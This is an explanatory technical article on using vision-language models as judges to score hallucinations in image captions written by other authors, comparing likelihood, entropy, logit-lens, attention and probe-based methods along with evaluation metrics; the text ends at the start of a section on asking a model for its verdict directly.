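# Can a multimodal model reliably score hallucinations in text it did not write?

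## What does it mean to score hallucinations in someone else's text?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and read street signs. The text often contains claims that the image contradicts or does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Finding them by hand is slow, so developers, auditors and benchmark makers frequently use a vision-language model for this too. They give it the image and a finished text, and it returns a score for how much of the text the image does not support.

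The judge is the model that scores the text. The author is whoever wrote the text, and an author that is a model is also called the generator. A model that scores its own text is self-scoring, while scoring text by any other author is outside scoring. Most of the practical demand is for outside scoring, but a family of detection methods developed around self-scoring. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines seven methods that read signals from a model while it generates a caption. Applying such a method to another author's text requires an assumption that self-scoring does not.

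### From image to text

*Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes the three parts of a typical multimodal model. A visual encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into vectors. A connector maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image vectors followed by the prompt vectors as one sequence, and continues it.

It does so one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each layer the model holds a vector for every token, the hidden state, and computes it by attending only to that position and earlier ones. As *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the last step, a matrix converts the final hidden state of the latest token into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks the most probable one, or draws one at random in proportion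 to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the same loop. If $v$ stands for the image, $x$ for the prompt and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid v, x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

A model might describe an image of three apples as "There are five apples and a banana". After "There are", it might have given "three" a probability of 0.85 and "five" 0.04 (invented numbers), so random sampling would produce "five" about one time in 25. But the model may also have processed the image badly, in which case "five" could have had the highest probability. Someone reading the response can't tell these cases apart, though they leave very different traces inside the model. In both cases, "five" becomes part of the input for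 every later token. Training doesn't rule out such errors, because the standard objective rewards predicting the next token, and *Logit Lens Supervision* points out that it contains no incentive to preserve the content of the image.

### What counts as a hallucination

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as content that the image contradicts or fails to support. Omissions don't count, so if an image shows apples on a table, a response that leaves out the table is incomplete but contains no hallucination. The paper's annotators sorted errors into four main types and labeled the rare errors that fit none of them "other".

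The banana is an invention, because nothing in the image corresponds to it. "Five" is a miscounting. If the response had called the red apples green, or placed them under the table when they are on it, the error would be a mischaracterisation, because the apples are there but the description is wrong. The remaining type is misread text, such as giving "GOLD" for the word "GALA" on an apple's sticker, or copying the wrong number from a printed price tag. If there is no sticker, the annotators' rule counts "GOLD" as an invention.

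These types are not equally common. In the English training data that Mickus and colleagues released, mischaracterisation accounts for 44.1% of the span labels and invention for 40.4%, according to *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026). (A span is a stretch of characters or tokens that an annotator marks as hallucinated.) All the other types make up only about 15%, so a judge that is very bad at counting could still get a respectable overall score. Mickus and colleagues also found that annotators often chose one of the two main types where the expected label was the other.

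Deciding where a span begins and ends also takes judgement. The annotators had instructions to mark the minimum text that would need editing or deleting to make the answer correct, and to prefer content words. In the apples example, they would mark "five" and then either "banana", if they gave priority to content words, or "and a banana", if they gave priority to marking all the text that needs deleting.

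Claims that the image can neither confirm nor refute are harder to score. Mickus and colleagues count them as hallucinations. They treat "This is a beach in Thailand" as an error under a photograph of a generic tropical beach, but accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background. In *HalDec-Bench*, a benchmark of hallucination detectors for captions, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) let annotators label a sentence correct, incorrect or unknown, and exclude the unknown ones, such as a remark about smell or wind, from the evaluation. A judge that flags every unverifiable remark would therefore get credit for doing so under the first scheme but not the second.

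*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes conflicts with established world knowledge, such as a caption that mistakes the glass pyramid of the Louvre for the pyramids of Egypt. It separates these factuality errors from failures of faithfulness to the input. Scoring a text against an image mainly involves faithfulness, but the Louvre example shows that a judge also needs some knowledge of the world.

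### Who needs outside scoring

Benchmark makers need to score text from other models because they compare many models and want to judge them all by the same measure. Saito and colleagues collected captions from ten models and argue that a detector should work across all of them, since each has its own style and pattern of errors. Developers who train models on machine-written captions also want to filter out the bad ones, whichever model produced them. Mickus and colleagues argue that a test built on one model's output cannot show whether a detector understands hallucinations or has only adapted to that model's quirks, and that the model may be obsolete by the time the test appears.

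Auditors often have to score text without seeing how it was produced. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, describe social media platforms and news agencies that have to assess texts from users without knowing which model, if any, wrote them. Their work concerns text-only language models, but a platform that receives captioned images is in the same position. Even when the generator is known to be a closed commercial model, someone using its web interface sees only the text and not the computation that produced it. If a person wrote the caption, there are no model internals to inspect.

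*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in scoring hallucinations in someone else's text. The 27 teams received an image, a prompt and a response, and had to estimate the probability that each character in the response belonged to a hallucinated span. The responses came from five models and, in the test set, also from people.

### What a judge gives back

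The simplest output is a stated verdict, written by the judge as text. Saito and colleagues asked their judges to rate from 0 to 100 how well a sentence fits the image. Mickus and colleagues had one judge, Gemma 3 27B, reply with a single letter for the type of error. Any model that accepts images can do this, including one behind a web interface.

Token probabilities require more access. The evaluator looks up the probability the judge assigns to each token of the given text, rather than asking the judge for an opinion. Attention weights and hidden states lie deeper in the model. Attention weights record how strongly the computation for one token draws on each image patch or earlier word. An evaluator can compute a score directly from attention weights or hidden states, or train a probe on them, which is a small classifier that learns to predict from a hidden state whether the token is hallucinated.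 Token probabilities, attention weights and hidden states are all internal signals, meaning quantities computed inside the judge as it processes the text.

Authors often divide methods into "black-box" and "white-box", but they draw the line in different places. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, black-box methods use only a model's output text. In the study of internal signals by Chen and colleagues, black-box methods can also use output probabilities. So an auditor can't tell from the label alone what access a method needs.

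The auditor needs this access only to the judge, not to the caption's author. An auditor who doesn't know where a caption came from can still load an open model on local hardware and record its hidden states over that caption using a teacher-forced pass.

### The teacher-forced pass

In a teacher-forced pass, the evaluator runs a model over a finished text and records what the model computes at each token, without letting it choose the tokens. The name comes from training, where the model receives the correct previous token instead of its own guess.

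For the apples, the judge receives the image, the prompt and "There are", and computes a distribution over the next token. The evaluator records the probability of "five", perhaps 0.04, along with any attention weights and hidden states of interest. "Five" then goes into the sequence because the text contains it, even though the judge gave "three" the highest probability. The judge computes its distribution for the following token, and the process repeats until the text ends. Competition teams use both this method and the other outputs. Vázquez and colleagues list one team that prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 for structured lists of wrong spans, and another that combined teacher-forced passes of two open models with a classifier on hidden states and a separate check of individual claims.

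When the judge is also the generator and receives the same image and prompt, the pass essentially repeats the calculation that produced the text, because each token's probability depends only on the image, the prompt and the preceding tokens. With a different judge, the probabilities measure how likely that model would have been to choose the same tokens. A low probability for "five" may then reflect the three apples in the image, or it may reflect a judge that would have used digits. Similarly, a judge that usually opens captions with "The image shows" may assign a low probability to "There" as the first word. The probability alone does not distinguish a hallucination from a difference in wording.

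### Three claims in one

The premise that a judge can score someone else's text bundles together three claims, each of which can fail on its own.

One, about perception, is that the judge extracts the right facts from the image. If it miscounts the apples as five, no method of reading out a score will expose "five" in a caption as an error, except by luck. An experimenter can test this without a caption by asking the judge how many apples there are and whether there is a banana.

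The second claim is that a mismatch between image and text shows in the judge's verdict, its token probabilities or its internal signals. Perception alone does not guarantee this, because a judge might answer "three" when asked directly and still approve the sentence that says "five". The natural test keeps the image and the rest of the wording fixed, swaps "five" for "three", and measures whether the score changes. The result can depend on which output is measured, since a hidden state may encode a mismatch that the stated verdict does not reflect.

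The third claim is that errors are equally detectable whoever wrote the text. Testing it requires keeping the same judge while varying the author among the judge itself, other models and people. Authors also differ in which errors they make and how often, so the judge may do worse on one author's texts only because that author's errors are subtler. Ideally, the test would present the same false claim about the same image in several authors' wording. Success on the first two claims implies little about this one, because a method can work well on text the judge wrote and less well on text it would never have produced.

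### Measuring a score, and the trouble with thresholds

Suppose a judge scores ten statements about an image, giving more suspect statements higher scores. The scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the three statements scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 are hallucinated.

To turn scores into decisions, the evaluator sets a threshold and flags every statement that scores above it. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated statements that are flagged. At a threshold of 0.50, the judge flags six statements, three of them hallucinated, so precision is 3/6 = 0.50 and recall is 3/3 = 1. At 0.85, it flags two, both hallucinated, so precision is 2/2 = 1 and recall is 2/3. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.67 at the first threshold and 0.80 at the second.

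AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated statement scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. There are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs here, and all but one are in the right order (the correct statement at 0.80 outranks the hallucinated one at 0.70), so AUROC is 20/21, or 0.95. Chance is 0.50. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is commonly computed by ranking the statements by score and averaging the precision at each hallucinated one. Those precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, so AUPRC is 0.92. Its chance level is the share of hallucinated statements, here 0.30.

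That difference in chance levels matters when hallucinations are rare. For captions by the model LLaVA-1.5-13B, Chen and colleagues report that a score based on token probability alone reaches an AUROC of 72.2 on a scale of 100, and an AUPRC of 44.7 against a chance level of 22.8. Both figures describe the same ranking, but the AUPRC shows more clearly how many correct words a user would have to look through to find the hallucinated ones.

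Now suppose the same judge scores ten statements by another author and assigns low probability to that author's style throughout, so that every score $s$ becomes $0.5 + s/2$. The order, AUROC and AUPRC stay the same, but the lowest score is now 0.55 and the old threshold flags all ten statements.

| Author | Threshold | Flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 0.50 | 6 of 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
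| Familiar style | 0.85 | 2 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Unfamiliar style | 0.50 | 10 of 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.95 |

Saito and colleagues compute AUROC separately for each captioning model, which is a sensible way to compare judges but would not detect a shift of this kind.

Even without any shift, a threshold can stop being useful because authors differ in how often they err. Saito and colleagues found hallucinations in 26.6% of the sentences written by ShareGPT, one of their captioning models, and in 6.5% of those written by GPT-5. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the wrong sentences and falsely flags 10% of the correct ones, for both authors. In 1,000 ShareGPT sentences, it would flag about 213 correctly and 73 incorrectly, a precision of 74%. In 1,000 GPT-5 sentences, it would flag 52 correctly and about 94 incorrectly, a precision of 36%.

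Calibration, the adjustment of scores or thresholds to match observed error rates, is the usual remedy, but it requires labelled text. Mickus and colleagues tried it on a token classifier trained on internal signals from teacher-forced passes of the model LLaVA-NeXT. On randomly sampled model responses, the two-way version of the classifier caught 67% of hallucinated tokens, but only 18% of the tokens it flagged were hallucinated. For the version that also names the type of error, they recomputed the threshold for "no hallucination" on one author's texts at a time. Thresholds from human-written text, or from the text of any of four other models, raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.08, while thresholds from LLaVA-NeXT's own text lowered it by about 0.01 for every author. Mickus and colleagues attribute this to the bias that comes from tying a benchmark to one model, but the loss also appears on LLaVA-NeXT's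 own responses, which a failure to transfer between authors would not explain.

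## How is a hallucination score read out of a model that did not write the text?

Scores based on more than a model's stated verdict usually start with a teacher-forced pass, and running one on someone else's text requires choices that don't arise in self-scoring. A model's own caption comes with the prompt that produced it, which was "Describe this image in detail" in most experiments in the study of internal signals by Chen and colleagues. A newspaper caption has no prompt, so the evaluator has to make one up, and every probability in the pass depends on it.

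### Running the pass

The evaluator splits the text into tokens with the judge's tokenizer. If another model wrote the text, its original tokens usually can't be reused, because different model families split words differently. The judge then receives the image, the prompt and the whole text. Because the text already exists, the judge can process all the tokens at once. This gives the same numbers as processing them one at a time, since no position uses information from later ones.

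For each word, the evaluator can collect a probability and a hidden state from the judge, which come from adjacent positions. In "There are five apples", the probability of "five" comes from the final hidden state at "are", before the judge has processed "five". The hidden state of "five" comes from the next position, after the judge has processed the word.

Each of these readings is for a single token, but users want scores for words, sentences or whole answers. Chen and colleagues score an object by the first token of its first mention, and warn that a careless search for "table" can match "tablecloth". For descriptions, *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reads the model's state at the last token of each sentence or annotated span. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) averages the states over all tokens of an answer, which gives one score for the answer but doesn't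 show which word is wrong.

### Likelihood and entropy

The simplest score is the negative log-likelihood of a token. With $v$ for the image, $x$ for the prompt and $t_{<i}$ for the tokens before position $i$, it is

$$s_{\text{NLL}}(t_i) = -\log p(t_i \mid v, x, t_{<i}).$$

The score is 0 when the judge gives a token a probability of 1, and it rises as the probability falls. The rationale is that a judge that has processed the image correctly should give a low probability to a word the image doesn't support.

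Entropy uses the whole distribution over the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$H_i = -\sum_{w \in \mathcal{V}} p(w \mid v, x, t_{<i}) \log p(w \mid v, x, t_{<i}).$$

Entropy is high when the judge spreads its probability over many words. This makes sense as a warning sign for a model's own text, since a model with little evidence for any one word may well write something wrong. But when the judge scores someone else's text, entropy at a given position does not depend on which token the text actually contains there. Suppose that after "There are" the judge gives "three" a probability of 0.85, "some" 0.10 and "five" 0.05 (all the worked numbers here are invented). The entropy is 0.52, using natural logarithms, whether the caption continues with "three" or "five". The negative log-likelihood is 0.16 for "three" and 3.0 for "five". So if an experimenter swaps one number for the other, entropy does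 not change at that word, although it may change at later ones.

Entropy also can't distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. A judge may divide its probability evenly between "three" and "five" because it has hardly any evidence about the number, or because it has strong evidence for both. The entropy is 0.69 in both cases. Methods based on evidential uncertainty try to tell them apart. They often build on Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability in which a source of evidence can assign belief to a set of answers without dividing it among them.

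Suppose one source assigns 0.8 of its belief to "three" and 0.2 to "three or five", while another assigns 0.8 to "five" and 0.2 to the same pair. The product of the incompatible beliefs, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, measures their conflict. If each source instead assigns only 0.1 to its answer and 0.9 to the pair, the conflict is 0.01, and the combined belief that stays undecided, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, measures ignorance. Ideally, a model reading text it did not write would show ignorance at an unfamiliar word and conflict at a false number. But the sources would have to be quantities inside the network, and the theory does not specify which quantities count as evidence or what they are evidence for.

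### When the wording is unfamiliar

Likelihood has a more basic problem with outside text. Consider a photograph of three Bramleys, a large green variety of cooking apple. A model's caption contains the false word "five", and a caption by a person who knows apples contains the correct but rare word "Bramleys". To keep the example simple, treat each word as one token. The judge gives these probabilities with the image, and then again without it:

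| Word | Probability with image | Probability without image | Negative log-likelihood | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "five" (false) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 3.0 | −0.69 |
| "Bramleys" (true) | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 6.2 | +1.39 |

By likelihood alone, the true word looks far worse than the false one. Any threshold that catches "five" will also flag "Bramleys".

Averaging over a sentence doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues include, as a baseline, the mean negative log-likelihood of a sentence's tokens,

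$$\text{AvgProb} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p_j,$$

where $J$ is the number of tokens and $p_j$ the probability of token $j$. If each sentence has ten tokens and the other nine score 0.5 each, the model's false sentence averages 0.75 and the person's true sentence 1.07.

Researchers working on text-only models had already considered evaluators that differ from the generator. Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, run one language model over text that another may have written, which they call force decoding. They reduce the pass to four numbers for the whole text. Two are the lowest and the average probability of its tokens. The others are

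$$\text{Mpd} = \max_i\,[\,p(w_i^*) - p(t_i)\,], \qquad \text{mps} = \min_i\,[\,p(w_i^*) - p(w_i^-)\,],$$

where $w_i^*$ and $w_i^-$ are the most and least probable tokens at position $i$. In a large vocabulary the least probable token has a probability near zero, so mps is close to the lowest peak probability anywhere in the text. Quevedo and colleagues added Mpd specifically because the evaluator and the generator may differ. If a model always picks its most probable token and then scores its own output, Mpd is zero by construction. For an outside reader it measures the largest gap between the word that the reader favours and the word in the text, which for "five" in the earlier distribution is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80.

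They feed the four numbers to a small classifier that learns from labelled examples. On question answering in HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers, accuracy ranged from 0.73 with LLaMA-2-Chat-7B as the evaluator to 0.95 with BART, a much smaller model. Probabilities from a model that did not write the text can therefore be informative. But BART reached 0.96 without the text that the answer responds to, so the classifier may have learned how the benchmark's false answers tend to be worded.

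The log ratio in the table deals with unfamiliar wording more directly. It compares the same token in two passes, one with the image and one without:

$$r(t_i) = \log \frac{p(t_i \mid v, x, t_{<i})}{p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})}.$$

The value is positive if the image made the word more likely and negative if it made the word less likely. "Bramleys" is rare in both passes, so its rarity largely cancels out, leaving the fourfold increase in probability that came from the image. The image halved the probability of "five", so a threshold at zero separates the two words correctly.

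Two methods that Zhang and colleagues compare with their own use the same idea to prevent hallucinations while a model writes. PAI takes the scores the model computes with the image and subtracts those it computes from the text alone. Visual Contrastive Decoding contrasts the original image with a distorted copy. An evaluator scoring a finished text must similarly choose whether to remove the image or substitute another for it. Removing it gives the cleanest comparison, but some other scores can't be computed without image patches. To run several methods without visual information, Chen and colleagues used a plain gray image, because gray is closer to the average pixel value than black or white.

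The log ratio also has weaknesses. If the judge miscounts the apples as five, the image will raise the probability of "five". An image can also make a false word more likely by association. In one caption shown by Chen and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-13B describes a garage with a refrigerator, a microwave and a sink, but the sink is a hallucination. A picture of a refrigerator and a microwave would probably raise the probability of "sink" in many judges. Many correct words also score near zero because the preceding text already makes them predictable, as "a knife and" does for "fork", so a ratio near zero isn't evidence of an error.

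### Looking for the word in the image patches

Several methods avoid the probability of the next word and compare the word with the judge's representation of the image. Internal Confidence does this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, as if the model were about to produce a word from it. Applied to an image patch, it gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. If $u_{l,j}$ is the hidden state of patch $j$ at layer $l$, and $\text{LL}(u)_t$ is the logit-lens probability of token $t$, then

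$$s_{\text{IC}}(t) = 1 - \max_{l,j}\, \text{LL}(u_{l,j})_t.$$

If the highest probability from any patch is 0.70 for "apple" and 0.02 for "banana", their hallucination scores are 0.30 and 0.98. A high probability from one patch at one layer is enough to give a word a low score. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers and 576 patches, so each word's score depends on the highest of 18,432 probabilities.

Contextual Lens replaces the vocabulary lookup with a comparison of vectors. It takes the hidden state $h_l(t)$ of the word in the text and finds the patch that points in the most similar direction:

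$$s_{\text{CL}}(t) = 1 - \max_{l,j}\, \cos\big(u_{l,j},\, h_l(t)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Since a word's hidden state also depends on the text before it, "bank" after "river" can have a different state from "bank" after "money". Internal Confidence would treat both as the same token. Contextual Lens might also do better with "Bramleys" if the judge represents Bramleys much as it represents other apples. The logit lens, by contrast, may detect "apple" in the patches but barely detect the rarer name.

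GLSim, short for Global-Local Similarity, combines the comparison with patches with a comparison to the scene as a whole. For the local part, it uses the logit lens to choose the $k$ patches that give the word the highest probability, and averages their cosine similarity to the word's hidden state. The global part compares that state with $r_l$, the hidden state of the last token of the prompt, which comes after the image and can draw on all of it:

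$$s_{\text{GLSim}}(t) = 1 - \Big[w \cos\big(r_l, h_{l'}(t)\big) + (1-w)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top-}k} \cos\big(u_{l,j}, h_{l'}(t)\big)\Big].$$

The weight $w$ balances global similarity against local similarity, and $l$ and $l'$ are the chosen layers. With $w = 0.6$, a banana that fits the scene (global similarity 0.5) but matches no patch well (local similarity 0.1) scores 1 − (0.30 + 0.04) = 0.66. An apple with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.44. An invented prompt can influence this score even more directly than it influences the other scores, because the state of the prompt's last token represents the whole scene.

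These methods need no training, but choosing their settings requires labeled images. For models the original papers had not covered, Chen and colleagues chose the layers and weights that worked best on 500 training images with object annotations. The best $w$ for GLSim ranged from 0.3 for Qwen3VL-8B to 0.8 for InternVL2-8B. For Gemma-4-E4B it was 0.7 on one image collection and 0.1 on another. An auditor who reuses published settings for a new judge or a new kind of image may therefore get a much weaker detector.

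It's also unclear whether any of them would catch "five". A single patch can look like part of an apple without showing how many apples there are. Chen and colleagues tested only whether the objects named in a caption are in the image, so their results don't settle this.

### Following the attention

Attention weights offer another way to check whether a word has a connection to the image. For each attention head, one of several parallel attention calculations within a layer, the weights from a token to everything it can draw on add up to 1. SVAR, the Summed Visual Attention Ratio, adds up the part that goes to the image patches, over a range of layers, and averages over the $H$ heads:

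$$s_{\text{SVAR}}(t) = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{l=l_s}^{l_e}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A^{(l,h)}(t, j).$$

Here $A^{(l,h)}(t,j)$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to image patch $j$ (of $N$) in head $h$ of layer $l$. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means the token is more suspect. By default the sum covers layers 5 to 18, so its magnitude ranges from 0, when the token places no attention on the image, to 14.

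PAS, the Prelim Attention Score, measures the competition. It adds up the attention from a token to the caption tokens before it:

$$s_{\text{PAS}}(t_i) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j<i} A^{(l,h)}(t_i, t_j).$$

The reasoning is that attention to earlier text leaves less for the image, and that a model that relies on its own earlier words is more likely to hallucinate. This makes sense when the model wrote the text, because a model that has just written "refrigerator" and "microwave" may add "sink" simply because those words often appear together. But when the same model reads a person's caption, its attention to the earlier words can't have caused "sink" to appear, because the person chose that word.

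Neither score measures whether the image supports the word. A judge can attend strongly to three apples while it processes the word "five". By default, PAS uses the first layer, where no information has yet moved from the image to the word, so the score cannot reflect whether the judge has detected a mismatch between them. The number of earlier tokens also grows as a caption goes on, and both scores follow a word's position closely in several models.

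### Scores that learn from labelled text

A probe replaces a hand-written formula with one that it learns from examples. The developer runs a model over texts with known errors, stores a hidden state $h$ for each, and fits a logistic regression:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The result $\hat{y}$ lies between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat{y}$ is close to 1 for hallucinated text and close to 0 for correct text. This is a linear probe because it scores each state by a weighted sum. The probe uses whatever distinguishes the two groups in the training data. That may be a conflict with the image, but if the hallucinated captions are also longer or vaguer, the probe may be using length or vagueness.

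Miyazato and colleagues train a separate linear probe on each layer's hidden state and each attention head's output. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so this gives 784 attention probes and 28 hidden-state probes. They keep the best 30 attention probes and the best 10 hidden-state probes, select up to ten that work well together, and train a final logistic regression on their outputs. The labels come from GPT-4o-mini, which compares each answer with a human reference and marks wrong answers as hallucinated, so they cover factual errors as well as conflicts with the image.

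On CRAG-MM, a benchmark of questions about images, the best version reached an AUROC between 0.818 and 0.874, depending on the model. On the smaller MMMU-Pro, the version that used only hidden states did better than the mixture for all three models, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Only about 173 MMMU-Pro answers were available for choosing among hundreds of candidate probes, so some probes were bound to score well by chance.

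*VIB-Probe* starts from the outputs of all attention heads at once, more than 130,000 numbers per token in LLaVA-1.5-7B. An encoder compresses them into a vector $z$ of 256 numbers, and a linear layer turns $z$ into a hallucination probability. The training minimises

$$\text{BCE}(y, \hat{y}) + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid a)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first term, binary cross-entropy, penalises wrong predictions. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the encoder when the distribution of $z$ given the attention outputs $a$ differs from a standard normal distribution. This discourages $z from carrying information about $a$, so the encoder should keep only what helps with the prediction. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on M-HalDetect, a set of image descriptions with expert annotations, removing the second term lowered the AUPRC from 82.35 to 71.91. The compression clearly helps there, but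 it can't remove a misleading pattern that predicts the labels as well as a real conflict with the image does.

### HalluShift++

*HALLUSHIFT++* (Nath, Basu and colleagues, 2025) uses features that are easier to interpret. It takes 62 features from HalluShift, an earlier detector for text-only models that uses token probabilities and measures how internal distributions shift between layers, and adds 12 for vision-language models.

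Two of these measure whether an early layer $e$ and a late layer $f$ of the language model agree:

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(h^{(e)}, h^{(f)}) + 1\big], \qquad \text{and } 1 - c.$$

Nath and colleagues expect the layers to diverge when information from the image becomes distorted on its way through the model. The second feature adds no information to the first.

Two more features describe how concentrated the attention is. For each of the last three attention layers, the method sorts all $n$ weights $s_1 \le \dots \le s_n$ and computes a Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for inequality of income:

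$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{i}s_j}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i} - 1.$$

Its absolute value is near 0 when the attention is spread evenly and near 1 when a few weights dominate. The features are the mean and standard deviation over the three layers. Nath and colleagues interpret a high value as focus on the relevant part of the image, but the formula uses all the attention weights in a layer, so strong attention to a few earlier words would also raise the value.

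Five features describe confidence. At each position the method takes $p_{\max}$, the probability of the token the judge rates most likely, and its reciprocal, which the paper calls perplexity. From these it computes the mean and standard deviation of the perplexity, the mean of $p_{\max}$, the slope of $p_{\max}$ over the text, and the share of positions where $p_{\max}$ is below 0.5. The last three features measure repetition, such as the share of distinct tokens, and are computed from the text alone.

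HalluShift++ scores each chunk of a caption separately. A parser splits the caption into chunks that name an object ("apple"), an attribute ("red apple") or a relation ("apple on table"). For each chunk, the method adds the number of words, the number of chunks in the caption and the chunk's relative position as features. A three-layer neural network then assigns the chunk probabilities for four classes: correct, wrong object, wrong attribute and wrong relation.

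Nath and colleagues tested it on eight models and two image collections, and report AUROC values from 82.8 to 96.5, against 51.5 to 71.1 for the original HalluShift. Much of the gain seems to come from dividing the text into chunks. In their ablation, the AUROC was 61.2 without chunking and 84.7 with the full set. Relative position was the most important feature in the model they analysed, with a score of 0.214 against 0.031 for the next. The formulas suggest that the new internal features are computed once per caption. If so, they are the same for every chunk and cannot show which one is wrong, which would explain why position matters so much.

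The training labels may also cause problems when the method scores text by other authors. The method labels chunks by comparing them with reference annotations, and Nath and colleagues report checking the labels by hand. If a reference says only "apples" and the check misses the match, "Bramleys" is labelled a wrong object. Attribute errors make up less than 5% of the training samples, but mischaracterisation, which includes such errors, is the most common label in the English data of Mickus and colleagues.

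### A writer's states and a reader's states

When a model scores its own text with the same image and prompt, a teacher-forced pass reproduces the hidden states and attention weights it had while writing, apart from small numerical differences. This holds even if random sampling picked an unlikely word, because sampling happens after the model has computed the probabilities. The evaluator needs the original tokens, or a tokenizer that splits the text the same way, and has to process the image at the same resolution. Under these conditions, someone who saved only the caption can recover these states later.

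When applied to another author's text, the same procedure gives the states of a model that is reading the text, not writing it. At "are", the judge's state may strongly predict "three" when the next word is "five". A model that always writes its most probable token never produces such a mismatch in its own text. The mismatch could help the judge detect the error, but it can also occur where the text is right, as at "Bramleys", where the judge's most probable word may be "apples".

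The confidence features of HalluShift++ can change meaning when the model scoring a caption did not write it. HalluShift++ describes $p_{\max}$ as the model's confidence in the chosen token, which is accurate there because it generated its captions by always choosing the most probable token. For an outside reader, the most probable token may differ from the one in the caption. With the distribution from the earlier example, $p_{\max}$ is 0.85 and the perplexity is 1.18 even when the caption says "five", so these values reflect the judge's high confidence in a different word.

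A probe has a similar but less visible problem. If all its training states come from a model that was writing, it has learned to separate good from bad only among words that the model chose. When the model reads someone else's text, the probe might treat surprise in the model's states as a sign of hallucination and flag every unusual phrase, or it might ignore the surprise and miss "five". We can't predict which from the probe's formula, so we have to test the probe on text by other authors.

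Internal Confidence is the exception because it is computed from the image patches' hidden states, which come before the text in the sequence and so can't depend on the caption. For a given judge, image and prompt, "banana" gets the same score wherever it appears in the caption and whether the judge or someone else wrote it. The writer still affects the result through word choice, for example by writing "Bramleys" instead of "apples".

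The table lists what each score responds to and whose text its designers had in mind.

| Score | Responds to the word itself | Responds to earlier text | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | Yes | Yes | Any text, depending on the method |
| Entropy | No | Yes | Mainly the model's own text |
| Log ratio with and without image | Yes | Yes | Any text |
| Internal Confidence | Yes | No | The model's own captions |
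| Contextual Lens, GLSim | Yes | Yes | The model's own captions |
| SVAR, PAS | Yes | Yes | The model's own captions |
| Force decoding (Quevedo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Text by any model |
| EnsemHalDet | Yes | Yes | The model's own answers |
| HalluShift++ | Partly | Yes | The model's own captions |

Chen and colleagues test a different model as the reader only in an appendix, and Miyazato and colleagues record the model's states while it produces its own answer. Anyone can still apply these methods to other text, since the formulas and software return a number for any caption.

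*VIB-Probe* is harder to classify as reading the states of a model that is writing the text or one that is only reading it. Zhang and colleagues describe it as reading a model's attention outputs while the model generates text. For the yes-or-no questions in their experiments, however, they constructed a right and a wrong answer to each, so the model did not generate the answers. For captions, they had LLaVA-1.5-7B write the text but report results for four models, which suggests that the other three were reading LLaVA's captions. An auditor may have to check the description of the training data to find out whether a probe learned from a writer's states or a reader's.

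## Can a multimodal model recognise a hallucination when it is shown one?

An evaluator can ask the judge directly whether a text is right, without interpreting probabilities or hidden states. Judging a caption takes a different ability from writing an accurate one. A model that writes "five apples" for a picture of three, after an unlucky random draw, may still answer "three" when asked how many there are. Another model might never write "five" itself, yet accept it in someone else's fluent caption. A low hallucination rate in a model's own captions therefore doesn't show that it will judge well, so evaluators have to measure recognition separately.

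### Ways of asking

The quickest method is to ask the judge for one verdict on the whole text. This takes a single call, but the verdict doesn't show where the error is, and one wrong word in a long caption may hardly affect it. Saito and colleagues compromise by giving their judges one sentence at a time.

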